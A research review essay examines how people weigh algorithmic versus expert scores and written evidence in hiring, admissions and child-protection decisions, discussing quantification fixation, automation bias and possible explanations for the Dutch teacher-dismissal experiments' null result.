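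Text had more influence than a rating of the same text, although the researchers did not test whether the differences could be due to chance. School grades and test scores together still had at least 83 percent of the weight. Students who knew which evidence was good mostly used it, even when they also read a personal story. Predictions of grades were slightly less accurate with the text (.38) than with either kind of rating (.43 and .44), but the gap was statistically significant only after the researchers removed outliers.

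Other research on stories and statistics gives mixed results, according to the review by Niessen and colleagues. Stories have no consistent advantage when people decide whether to accept a general conclusion, but they seem to have more influence on decisions about individual cases, especially when told in the first person.

### When people favour the number

In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) report that when people choose between two options that are each better on a different attribute, they tend to favour the option that is better on whichever attribute is shown as a number. They call this *quantification fixation*. It appeared in 20 of their 21 experiments, and the remaining one tested a possible explanation for it.

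In one experiment, 2,000 people imagined being managers choosing which of two software engineers to promote. Employee A was more likely to advance through the ranks (95 against 80 percent), while B was more likely to stay with the company (90 against 70 percent). The experimenters sometimes replaced these figures with words. A was "almost certain" to advance and B had a "very good chance", while A was "likely" to stay and B "highly likely". Participants could see which percentage each phrase stood for, so everyone had the same information.

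| What participants saw as numbers | Chose A |
|---|---|
| Advancement only | 44.2% |
| Neither | 32.7% |
| Both | 27.9% |
| Retention only | 21.8% |

When both attributes were given in the same form, A's share did not differ significantly between words and numbers. When one attribute was in numbers and the other in words, A's share differed by 22 percentage points depending on which had the numbers. That is an odds ratio of about 2.8, larger than the 1.86 for wrong advice in the French hiring experiment. The numbers changed the choices of people who might have gone either way, but most participants in all four groups still chose B, the employee who was likely to stay.

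The effect also appeared when participants had money at stake. In another experiment by Chang and colleagues, 1,000 people chose one of two real online workers and earned a bonus for each trivia question that worker had answered correctly. They saw both workers' scores in a maths game and an angles game, with one game's scores shown in digits and the other's as partly filled bars. Participants chose the better mathematician 66.5 percent of the time when the maths scores were in digits, and 54.5 percent of the time when the angles scores were in digits. Maths scores predicted trivia results better than angles scores did, so participants who saw the angles scores in digits earned about 6 percent less.

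Chang and colleagues attribute the effect partly to how easily people can compare numbers. They had 2,000 people choose between two park projects, one with greater benefits and the other more efficient. When the scores were easy to compare (75/100 and 25/100), the project with greater benefits got 84.1 percent of the choices when benefits were given as numbers and 75.0 percent when efficiency was. Other participants saw the same values as awkward fractions (51/68 and 23/92), and the percentages were 72.7 and 78.4. This second group leaned slightly away from the attribute given as numbers, so numbers may have no advantage when they are hard to compare.

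This makes it more plausible that the algorithm's numeric matching rates explain part of the French result. But a preference for numbers should also have led the recruiters to favor the algorithm when it was right, and in those cases they followed the expert slightly more.

### Why the results differ

The two groups of experiments used very different kinds of words. "Highly likely" is a vaguer way of writing 90 percent, so anyone who has the number can ignore the phrase without losing information. A personal statement contains details that a rating leaves out. People may therefore favour a number over a phrase that means the same thing, while giving a story more weight than a number that summarises it.

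Whether the words contain a verdict probably matters less, since a clear verdict in words still had less influence than the equivalent number in a further experiment by Chang and colleagues. Participants chose between two conference venues that a committee had rated on how easy they were to reach and how sustainable they were. They saw one rating as a number and the other as a verdict such as "excellent" or "moderate", with a key to convert between them. The venue that was easier to reach got 78.0 percent of the choices when ease of access was shown as a number and 60.8 percent when sustainability was shown as a number.

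First-hand knowledge is another possible difference, because the students whose predictions lost the most accuracy had conducted the interviews themselves. Watching a recording didn't reduce accuracy, but predictions after watching were no more accurate than those after conducting an interview (.28 and .31). The experiments differed mainly in how well people predicted without an interview. The managers in the airline experiment also predicted less accurately with somebody else's interview scores, and the students in the Dutch admissions experiment gave their own ratings of a statement no more weight than a stranger's.

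According to *New publication on interviewer overconfidence* (2022), a research group's note on three laboratory studies, interviewers overestimate how valid their own questions are. A real manager who wrote the evaluation may therefore defend it more stubbornly than someone who only read it. None of the Dutch participants had written the evaluations or met the teachers, so first-hand knowledge cannot explain why they followed the written evaluations.

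Only one in ten people in the Dutch task dropped the lowest-scored teacher. The scores, a 4, a 6 and an 8 on the same ten-point scale, were easy to compare, and the evaluations were too short to form much of a narrative. If people simply favoured numbers, far more of them would have dropped that teacher.

Quantification fixation may still have affected participants in the Dutch experiments. Chang and colleagues measured how far a number shifts choices, and it can shift some choices without changing what most people choose. The Dutch experiments had no version with the score in words, such as "below average", so participants might have followed the score even less if it had been in words. The evaluations may also have differed more than the scores did. A plainly poor write-up gives a board a reason to let that teacher go, while a 4 only predicts future performance. Participants may also have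 assumed that whoever wrote the evaluation had seen the teacher at work, which would be a sensible reason to trust it more than a prediction.

An experimenter could test these explanations by replacing the written evaluation with a rating from the same evaluator, such as 8 out of 10, for half the participants. If participants give numbers more weight than words, even fewer should drop the teacher with the lowest ILE score. If the written evaluation was persuasive because it gave reasons, more should drop that teacher. If participants cared only about the evaluator's verdict, the change should make little difference.

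## What people do with algorithmic scores in real selection decisions

Employers and public agencies that use algorithmic scores often record how far their staff follow them. These records almost never include an equivalent expert score, because hardly anyone pays for the same prediction from both an algorithm and a panel of experts. The records therefore cannot show whether people follow a score more when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from experts. Unlike experiments with imaginary teachers, however, they can show how much a score changes decisions about real jobs, university places and families.

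Agreement rates alone are not enough to show whether people follow a score, because a manager can agree with a score without having looked at it. The more useful studies record what people decided without the score or with a different one.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

The largest record comes from 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015; *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied what happened when these firms introduced a hiring test. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their skills and personality, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred. The records cover about 400,000 applicants and 91,000 hires by 445 managers.

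Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed just over 25 percent longer than those hired without it, in jobs that people typically left after about three months.

Managers still overruled it often. Hoffman and colleagues count an exception each time a manager hires an applicant while someone with a better rating goes unhired. They then compare the total with the largest number possible:

exception rate = exceptions made / most exceptions possible

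Suppose ten green and ten yellow applicants apply for four jobs, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow. The yellow was hired ahead of seven greens, which counts as seven exceptions. The maximum would be 40, if the manager hired four yellows ahead of all ten greens, so the exception rate is 7 out of 40, or 17.5 percent.

The average exception rate was 22 percent. A manager would reach 100 percent only by hiring the worst-rated applicants available. Choosing at random would give a rate of about 32 percent in a pool with the average mix of ratings and the average share of applicants hired. The managers were therefore closer to choosing at random than to always following the ratings. Their true rate was probably somewhat lower, because the data include hires but not job offers. If a manager hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down, the hire would look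 like an exception.

A manager may overrule a test because meeting the applicant revealed something the questionnaire missed, so overruling alone is not evidence of algorithm aversion. Better-informed managers should make more exceptions, but so will managers who favour certain kinds of people or put too much faith in interviews. Hoffman and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by looking at how the hires turned out. If managers overruled the test mainly because they knew better, those who did so more often should have hired people who stayed longer.

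Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicants. According to an earlier draft cited by Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication, when managers hired a yellow applicant first and the passed-over green applicants later, the green applicants stayed about 8 percent longer. At the six firms that measured output, the people hired as exceptions were no more productive either.

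Many of these managers were therefore probably biased or mistaken, but not necessarily about algorithms in particular, since they might have overruled a consultant's ratings just as often. In the laboratory, interviews made students' predictions worse even when the number they should have trusted was an ordinary grade average rather than an algorithm's score.

### When recruiters know how accurate the AI is

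For a field experiment in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to screen 44 résumés each for what they believed was a real software engineering vacancy. The applicants' details came from an OECD survey of adult skills that included a maths test. Dell'Acqua told the recruiters to select on maths ability alone, so every decision had a right answer. They could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

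Some recruiters worked alone. The rest received recommendations from one of three AI systems and learned in advance how accurate it was. They judged 12 practice résumés with feedback, then the remaining 32 without it.

| Stated accuracy of the AI | Followed the AI | Decided correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% |
| More than 99% | 85% | 85% |

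Recruiters followed a more accurate AI more often, as they should. The West Point cadets likewise followed well-tested advisers more than untested ones.

Dell'Acqua argues that good AI makes people careless. Recruiters with the weakest AI made slightly better decisions than those with the 85 percent AI, but the difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = .52). The difference is larger on a scale that also counts how confident recruiters were (p = .06). Recruiters with the weakest AI spent about 30 seconds on each résumé, compared with about 20 for those with no AI. Those with the 85 percent AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so it's more accurate to say that the weak AI made people try harder than that the good AI made them careless.

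Recruiters following the AI too little was a bigger problem in this experiment than following it too much. Those given an AI that was 85 percent accurate could have matched its accuracy by accepting every recommendation, but they overruled it often enough to score about 11 percentage points lower. Those given the nearly perfect AI scored about 15 points below its accuracy.

The rates in the table also exaggerate the AI's influence. A recruiter who is right 72 percent of the time and never looks at the AI's advice would still agree with an AI that is right 85 percent of the time in about 66 percent of cases, if the two made mistakes independently. The actual rate of 74 percent is only 8 points higher. For the weakest AI, the same calculation gives 61 percent, which is higher than the 53 percent rate at which recruiters followed it. Perhaps recruiters tended to reject advice from a system they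 knew to be fallible, or perhaps Dell'Acqua's measure of following is narrower than simple agreement. None of the recruiters had a human adviser, so we don't know whether they would have overruled an equally accurate colleague as often.

### Screeners who learned of the algorithm's choice

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) directly compares people who knew an algorithm's choice with people who didn't. A large company was hiring software engineers. From about 40,000 applicants, an algorithm picked roughly 800 with at least a 10 percent chance of a job offer. The company automatically interviewed a random half of them and left the other half to its usual screeners.

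Screeners who didn't know which applicants the algorithm had picked approved 60 percent of its picks, not counting applicants who had withdrawn. When screeners learned that the algorithm had suggested an interview, they agreed 85 percent of the time, which gives an odds ratio of about 3.8.

This is strong evidence that the recommendation changed what screeners said, but weaker evidence about what they would have done. The blind screeners were deciding whether an interview took place, while the informed screeners were commenting on interviews the company had already granted, so disagreeing would not have changed the outcome.

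Agreeing with the algorithm was also reasonable, because when Cowgill predicted who would pass the interview, adding the screeners' ratings to the algorithm's score did not improve the prediction. The screeners had no information about the algorithm's performance, though, so they could not have known this.

It is not clear enough who the screeners thought they were agreeing with. According to another part of Cowgill's paper, an unfinished draft, the company hid the algorithm from ordinary recruiting staff and recorded its picks as if a human screener had made them. Cowgill does not explain how this fits with telling screeners about the algorithm. The practice shows that an employer could vary the labels on live applications by telling some screeners that an algorithm had picked a candidate and others that a colleague had.

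### Two scores for the same college applicant

Admissions officers at a selective American university were less influenced by algorithmic scores. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two models that predicted admission about equally well. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 cycle, officers saw a score from 1 to 10 from one of the models, chosen at random. The two models' scores differed for 14,305 applicants, by two points on average, so chance determined whether officers saw the higher or the lower score.

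Officers admitted about 4.4 percent of these applicants when they saw the higher score and 4.0 percent when they saw the lower one. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = .21), and Lee and colleagues conclude that decisions were "largely invariant" to the score shown.

That is a little too strong. They note that the data rule out an effect larger than about one percentage point, but the university admitted so few of these applicants that an effect of that size would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

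The paper's analysis by size of disagreement also contains an error. For applicants whom the first model rated higher, the published effects have the wrong sign. When the scores were three points apart, for example, officers admitted 5.3 percent of these applicants after seeing the higher score and 1.6 percent after seeing the lower one, but the paper reports a negative effect.

With the signs corrected, the results give more reason to suspect an effect among applicants whose scores differed by at least two points. Officers admitted about 4.2 percent of them after the higher score and 3.1 percent after the lower one, a difference that would arise by chance about 1 percent of the time. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody chose the two-point cut-off in advance. The effect also does not grow steadily as the gap between scores widens, and it reverses when the gap is five points.

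Any influence the scores had was still much smaller than the raw admission rates suggest. Applicants with high scores were admitted far more often than those with low scores, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that the scores mattered to decisions. But the scores were based on much of the same material that the officers judged, so scores and decisions would agree even if officers never looked at the scores.

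The university had also given officers little reason to defer to the score. It presented the score as a rough guide to which applications needed attention and set no cut-off for admission. Officers also read essays and recommendation letters.

### Staff who saw wrong scores

The closest record of how staff handle wrong scores comes from child protection rather than personnel decisions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gave most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. It also flagged the reports with the highest predicted risk that a child would be removed from home. Flagged reports nominally had to be investigated, but a worker could decide against it with a supervisor's approval.

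A technical fault then fed the model some wrong inputs, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions.

Workers investigated 66 percent of all flagged reports and 57 percent of those that the tool flagged by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent when the correct score was higher and about 30 percent otherwise.

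De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that workers could often tell when the tool was wrong. But the workers may not have noticed any errors. Someone who never looked at the score and judged each report by the call and the family's records would also investigate more of the families whose risk the score understated.

Workers still gave the tool some weight. Before the county introduced it, they investigated 58 percent of the reports that would have deserved a flag. Afterwards they investigated 71 percent of such reports, while the share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45 percent.

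Unlike many managers, the workers could look up the family's history in the county's database, which held the correct information even when the model received wrong inputs. They had also learned to do the job without a score. A school principal can watch a teacher at work but usually cannot check the calculations behind a value-added score.

### Rules and workload

In Allegheny County, a rule made overruling the tool harder but still allowed it. A formula can also determine most of a decision in advance, as in Sarah Wysocki's case in Washington. In Houston, teachers could not find out whether their scores were right.

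The Houston school district used value-added scores in decisions to end teachers' contracts. A private software company calculated the scores by a secret method. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, a federal judge ruled in May 2017 that the teachers' due-process claim could go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district had told teachers that correcting one score would mean rerunning the analysis for everyone, which would be expensive and could change their colleagues' results. The two sides settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores the teachers could not verify.

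Under such a system, a principal who suspects an error has little basis for challenging the score. If the principal accepts it, that is better evidence about the appeals process than about trust in algorithms.

Workload can have a similar effect without a formal rule. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiting professionals who had used generative AI in hiring, between September and December 2025. Most insisted that they made the decisions themselves. But one who used an AI tool to filter applicants saw no need to check whom it had removed. Another "almost blindly" advanced the 15 percent of candidates that an AI agent had approved, and still felt in control because the agent only followed instructions.

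When a tool filters applicants and nobody checks the ones it rejects, the employer follows every rejection. The recruiter never sees a low score beside a good résumé, so never has to decide which to trust.

Some recruiters used AI because their employers told them to or made it a company goal. Others said they felt pushed toward automatic filters because they received so many applications, many from people who were using AI to apply for jobs they weren't suited to. These applications also made some recruiters suspicious of résumés that matched the job too perfectly, so they relied more on gut instinct. AI can therefore also increase the weight recruiters give to personal impressions.

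Recruiters also used AI in the part of the process that is supposed to provide a separate human view. They used it to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, and to summarise interviews for the hiring manager. One recruiter said it was very uncommon for anybody to go back to the transcript. In the Dutch experiments, the written evaluation is independent evidence against the score. If AI produces both the evaluation and the score, they are likely to share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

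These interviews describe how such habits arise but cannot show how common they are, because Surati and colleagues looked for recruiters who used generative AI, and only a small fraction of the 560 people they contacted took part.

### Comparing real decisions with the experiments

Three of the studies allow a comparison between decisions made with a score and decisions made without it, or with a lower one.

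| Decision | Without the score, or with a lower one | With the score, or with a higher one |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an algorithm's pick for interview (Cowgill) | 60% | 85% |
| Investigating the highest-risk reports (De-Arteaga and colleagues) | 58% | 71% |
| Admitting a college applicant (Lee and colleagues) | 4.0% | 4.4% |

Only about one in ten Dutch participants let the lowest-scored teacher go, compared with Cowgill's 85 percent. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers chose the cases. In the Dutch experiments, the lowest-scored teacher always had more favorable written evidence, whereas a real score usually agrees with much of the other evidence.

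The mistaken flags in Allegheny County are a closer match, and workers there still followed the tool 57 percent of the time. That is far more often than in the Dutch experiments, but some of the flagged families may have needed an investigation anyway. The hiring managers studied by Hoffman and colleagues behaved more like the Dutch participants, often preferring their own impression of a person to a score. People did not follow scores automatically in either the field or the experiments, but how often they resisted varied.

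Stakes alone are a poor explanation for how much people rely on a score. Cowgill's screeners, whose answers had no consequences, moved a long way toward the algorithm, while admissions officers deciding on real places barely moved, so higher stakes might seem to make people rely less on a score. But in child protection, where a mistake can lead to a child's death, the tool seems to have changed many decisions.

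Experience with scores has no consistent effect either. The benefits of the hiring test grew over time, and Hoffman and colleagues suggest that managers needed practice to use it well. Judges in Virginia, however, used risk scores less over the years, according to Lee and colleagues' summary of research by Stevenson and Doleac. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were about as accurate in the second half of the main task as in the first.

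The rules for overriding a score fit the pattern better. Admissions officers could disregard the score freely, and it had little effect on their decisions. Call workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject a flag, and they followed most flags, including most of the mistaken ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because the workplaces differ in many other ways and the county introduced its score and its approval rule together. But needing a supervisor's approval to override a score gives workers the same reason to accept it whether an algorithm or a panel of experts produced it.

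## Why the expected automation bias may not appear

Participants in the Dutch experiments, unlike the call workers in Allegheny County, could freely reject a score, and most did, whether it came from an algorithm or from experts. In the two experiments with citizens, 11.1 percent followed the algorithm and 10.5 percent followed the experts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had expected a clear gap because people in earlier experiments had followed automated aids even when their own instruments contradicted the aids. The Dutch task differed from those experiments in several ways, any of which might explain why the bias did not appear.

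### The conflict was in plain view

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best known of the earlier experiments, and *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes it in more detail. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took constant attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. If they missed a gauge, it returned to normal after ten seconds. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were.

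The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 percent for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65 percent of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it. The abstract of the 1999 paper states that students without the aid did better, but that is true only of the events the aid got wrong.

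If the students neglected the gauges because checking them meant looking away from the target, the Dutch design removed the cause of the bias. Participants had no second task, and a table showed each teacher's score beside her written evaluation, so they could find a reason to disagree with the algorithm without looking anything up.

Skitka's later experiments support this explanation. Two hundred students imagined that a computer and a set of gauges disagreed about an aircraft engine, a car or a nuclear reactor. They read how often each source was right, between 50 and 90 percent of the time, and chose which to follow. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to 1 (always the computer), the averages were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04, so students given both readings did not favour the computer. In the aircraft version, they mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concludes that the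 students in the simulator had failed to check the gauges, rather than checking them and dismissing the readings.

Airline pilots may skip checks too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots in simulated flights were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. It is easier to make this mistake about cues one never checked than about an evaluation that is still on the screen.

Part of the 65 percent may have a different cause, because the aid's wrong instructions were to act when the gauges implied that students should do nothing. People seem to prefer acting when they are unsure. In the reactor scenario, students leaned towards whichever source supported a shutdown, whether it was the computer (0.36) or the gauges (−0.38). Participants in the Dutch task could not choose between acting and doing nothing, since they all had to end somebody's contract. But a preference for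 acting cannot explain why students with the aid missed so many events that it had not announced.

More importantly, nobody in Skitka's experiments received the same instructions from a human. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc criticise the research on American courts for the same omission. A student busy with a joystick might have trusted a co-pilot's wrong call just as readily. The cockpit experiments are good evidence that people stop checking when something else seems to be checking for them, but no evidence that a machine has this effect more than a person does. The Dutch result therefore contradicts them less than it seems to.

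Another of Skitka's experiments, with 144 students, shows how hard it is to make busy people check. Telling students that they must verify every instruction, putting the word "Verify" on the screen and adding a second crew member all made little difference. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among students who had learned only that they could check, but the teaching had no effect on how many unannounced events they missed. This is discouraging for the AI Act's approach of making overseers aware of automation bias, because awareness reduced only one of the two kinds of error.

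A direct test would again hide the conflict at first. Participants would see the three ILE scores but would have to open a separate file to read each evaluation, under a time limit and with another task to finish. Half would be told that an algorithm produced the scores, and half that consultants did. If the explanation is right, participants should open fewer files after seeing an algorithm's scores, and a source effect should appear that is absent when the evaluations are in the table. If both groups open equally few files, they are saving effort regardless of who or what produced the scores.

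### Both scores came with the same stated accuracy

Participants in the Dutch experiments read that the ILE score was 95 percent accurate, whether it came from the algorithm or the consultants. That removed one reason to follow the algorithm more than the experts. On this account, citizens would have followed the algorithm more if the instructions had left out the figure.

The cockpit experiment fits this account poorly. The students knew that the gauges were always right, and they underestimated the aid, guessing afterwards that about 82 percent of its instructions had been correct when the true figure was 94 percent. They still followed most of its incorrect instructions, so people can over-rely on a machine without overestimating its accuracy.

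Such a belief may still contribute. Students who thought the aid had made their responses more accurate followed more of its wrong instructions (r = .59), and students who thought it had often been wrong followed fewer (r = −.44). Skitka describes the second result backwards, as if the students who thought the aid most reliable had made the fewest errors. Students gave these opinions after the flights, though, so some may have been justifying what they had already done.

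People can still prefer an algorithm when told it is only as accurate as a person. In Sele and Chugunova's Zurich experiment, two-thirds of participants chose the algorithm's prediction over another participant's, even though they had read that both were equally accurate.

In addition, probably few of the Dutch participants took the 95 percent accuracy figure at face value. Someone who believed that a score was almost always right would have a strong reason to let the teacher with the 4 go, but only about one citizen in ten did. The figure may have meant little to them, because it is unclear what 95 percent accuracy means for a prediction on a ten-point scale. If most participants ignored the figure, it can hardly have made them think the two sources were equal, though they may already have thought so.

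An experimenter could vary both the source of the score and its stated accuracy, giving some participants no accuracy figure, some 70 percent and some 95 percent. Participants would also estimate how often the score is right. If the bias is missing because both sources were described as equally accurate, participants given no figure should rate the algorithm as more accurate than the expert and follow it more. Both differences should be smaller among participants given a figure.

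### Few participants had seen a good algorithm at work

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc favour the explanation that their participants had not yet learned to trust algorithms. Pilots and hospital staff trust automation because they use reliable systems every day. Most Dutch citizens in 2020 had little idea that public bodies used algorithms, and the civil servants in 2021 had just heard about one that went badly wrong in the benefits scandal, which a third of them gave as their example of government use. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore expect deference to grow as officials work with systems that perform well, and think it is too soon to stop worrying about automation bias.

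But automation bias doesn't seem to require long experience. The people who followed 65 percent of the aid's mistakes were students who had completed two five-minute practice runs. They then spent more than an hour with an aid that was right about most events, which may have been enough to make them stop checking. The explanation is more plausible if it refers to recent experience with a particular system. Each participant in the Dutch experiments saw one set of scores, made one decision and never learned whether the scores were any good.

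The survey data offer little support for this explanation. Among citizens who read about the algorithm, 21 percent knew that public organisations used such systems, but knowing this made no significant difference to whether they followed the score. Civil servants who knew about such systems followed the algorithm less. But people can know that the tax office used an algorithm without having benefited from one, so these answers are a poor measure of good experience.

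The three Dutch experiments also took place before the release of ChatGPT. If ordinary exposure to AI made people defer to it more than to humans, later experiments should find larger source effects. The West Point cadets, who took part in May 2025, switched their answers about equally often after advice from an AI and from a human analyst. Kahn and colleagues conclude that training in decision-making and in AI can reduce the risk of automation bias, which would mean that some kinds of experience reduce deference. The experiment cannot settle whether ordinary exposure increases deference, because it didn't compare cadets who use AI regularly with cadets who don't, and identifying aircraft is very different from deciding whether to end a contract.

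Evidence from Catalonia seems to better support the idea that routine use leads to deference. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials there disagree only 3.2 percent of the time with RisCanvi, a system that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Only about two in ten of the prisoners it classes as high-risk reoffend, but the officials probably do not know this because the system does not display it.

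The officials may have reached many of the same ratings as RisCanvi on their own. An official who changes a rating also needs a second person to validate the change, so agreeing takes less work, as it does in Allegheny County. The figure doesn't show that officials trust RisCanvi more than they did when it was new, or more than they would trust a psychologist's rating under the same rule.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest an experiment in which people use an algorithm repeatedly, to see whether their trust grows. It would need a comparison group who receive the same advice, with the same record of success, from consultants, because participants will probably rely more on any adviser who keeps being right. Repeated use would explain automation bias only if adherence to the algorithm rose faster than adherence to the consultants, or fell more slowly after a mistake.

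### People may see judging a teacher as human work

People might also tend to follow algorithms in general, but not when the task seems to need a person. Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, asked 228 people in the United States to read about a managerial decision made by either a person or an algorithm. Some decisions needed "mechanical" skills, such as processing quantitative data, and others needed "human" skills, such as subjective judgment and understanding emotion. Participants considered the algorithm as fair and trustworthy as the manager for mechanical decisions, but less fair and trustworthy for decisions that needed human skills, because they thought it lacked intuition.

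Lee had predicted the opposite, that an algorithm would seem fairer than a manager where the manager's preferences could influence the result, because an algorithm has no favourites. Participants apparently worried less about bias than about whether a machine could judge people at all, and some described an algorithmic evaluation as dehumanising.

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found a similar pattern in people's behavior. Consumers clicked less often on an advertisement for dating advice when the advice came from an algorithm instead of a person, but the source made no difference for financial advice.

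People probably think humans are better suited than algorithms to predicting how well somebody will teach. If so, participants may have thought the algorithm more precise but less suited to the job, and the two opinions may have cancelled out. The civil servants' preference for the experts would also fit this explanation if the scandal had weakened their tendency to favour algorithms.

A cancellation between the two forces can explain any result. A source effect of zero would mean that they are equal, a positive one that the pull towards machines is stronger, and a negative one that it is weaker. For the citizens, the forces would have to be roughly equal in two separate experiments, though the confidence interval for the odds ratio across both experiments (0.77 to 1.48) allows for a moderate imbalance. The theory therefore needs independent evidence that both forces were present, and the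 Dutch experiments contain none.

Lee's experiment is only indirect evidence, too. Participants judged decisions that an algorithm had made alone, rather than making their own, and may have pictured themselves as the employee. A school board that receives a score still makes the final decision and can add the human judgment that the algorithm lacks, so it has less reason to object. Other research on judging individuals does not show the expected reluctance either. Kennedy and colleagues found that people trusted algorithmic assessments of criminal defendants more than those of human experts.

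An experimenter could test whether another effect cancels out automation bias by keeping the same table of scores and evaluations but varying the decision. Some participants would choose which teacher loses her contract, while others would choose which teacher takes on an extra hour of timetabled supervision, a duty that depends on punctuality and record-keeping. If people do favour algorithms but the human side of the contract decision offsets this, they should follow the algorithm more than the experts when assigning supervision, and both about equally when deciding who loses her contract.

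### Participants had information that the score might have missed

People have a specific reason to overrule advice when they know something the adviser doesn't. The Dutch participants had a written evaluation from an HR officer, and they may have assumed that the ILE score did not take it into account.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested how people use such information. They asked 752 online participants to act as hiring managers and paid them for each correct decision. Participants studied ten past decisions and then predicted whether each new candidate should be hired, first alone and again after seeing a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both saw ratings of education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating of "personality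 fit", which they knew the AI could not see. This rating mattered most in the formula that determined the right answer.

Among participants who saw only the AI's recommendation, agreement with it fell from 88.7 to 77.3 percent once they had the extra rating, and their accuracy rose by about 18 percentage points. People can evidently use what they know to overrule an AI. But some of the fall would have happened even if their opinion of the AI had not changed, because people with better information disagree with it more often. Everyone also completed the two halves in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have contributed.

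Other participants saw the AI's reasoning before its recommendation. Their agreement fell less, from about 90–91 percent to 81–82 percent, and the extra rating improved their accuracy by only 15 or 16 points. Long chains of reasoning had about the same effect as short ones. The Dutch participants saw only a number, which may have been easier to overrule than a number accompanied by an argument. Many AI systems now display their reasoning, so the same 4 might influence a school board more.

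Forming one's own opinion first seems to protect less than having extra information. Agudo and colleagues ran two experiments in which Spanish-speaking participants read witness statements and judged whether a defendant was guilty. An AI's assessment was correct in two-thirds of the cases and contradicted the statements in the rest. One group judged each case before seeing the assessment, while the other saw the assessment first and had to confirm or change it.

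In the first experiment, which had 150 participants, 66.2 percent of those who had not yet seen the AI's wrong assessment judged the case correctly, compared with 36.8 percent of those who had already seen it. Once the first group had seen the assessment too, only 43.2 percent answered correctly, not significantly more than the 34.2 percent in the other group at the same step.

Few people in either group adopted the wrong assessment outright. In the first experiment, 13.5 percent of those who first judged for themselves did so, compared with 19.7 percent of those who did not. In the second, which had 260 participants, 21.1 percent of those who judged first and 24.2 percent of the others did so at least once in three cases. Both differences are in the expected direction, but neither is close to statistical significance. Asking managers to write down their own view before they see a score may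 be harmless, but on this evidence it would do little to stop the score from influencing them.

Neither team included a human adviser, which matters more for this explanation than for the others. If ignoring the evaluation is a good reason to reject the algorithm's score, it is an equally good reason to reject the consultants' score. Extra information can therefore explain why about nine in ten citizens overruled both scores, but not why they did so equally often. It could even lead participants to prefer the consultants' score, if they imagined that the consultants had visited the school or spoken to the HR officer.

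A study could test this by telling half of the participants that the ILE score already takes the written evaluation into account, and the other half that whoever produced the score never saw it. If people overrule scores because they have information that the score leaves out, far more should follow the score in the first group. Comparing responses to the algorithm's and the consultants' scores would then show whether people had been assuming that consultants had information the algorithm lacked.

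### Overruling the score cost nothing

Nobody lost a job in the Dutch experiments, and no participant had to face a parent, a union or a judge, so they could follow their sympathies. Participants had to dismiss someone, so "caution", the usual word for this behavior, needs qualifying. About four in five citizens chose the teacher with the worst evaluation, presumably because that dismissal was the easiest to justify to themselves.

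People's considered answers can differ from what they do under pressure. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a simulator study in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running. A survey about three imaginary teachers is much more like the questionnaire than the simulator.

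The effect of real consequences is less clear. A manager who has to justify a dismissal might want a score for protection, and might prefer an algorithm's score to a consultant's because it looks impartial. But responsibility for the decision could equally make the manager read the evaluation more carefully. In the study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots randomly assigned to be accountable for their performance did not differ significantly from the others. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other cues and made fewer errors, but this may be because conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more.

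So realism could reveal a hidden automation bias or reduce one, and the explanation offers no prediction until someone specifies which. Stakes had no consistent effect in real workplaces either. The explanation does establish that the Dutch percentages poorly predict how many managers would follow a score.

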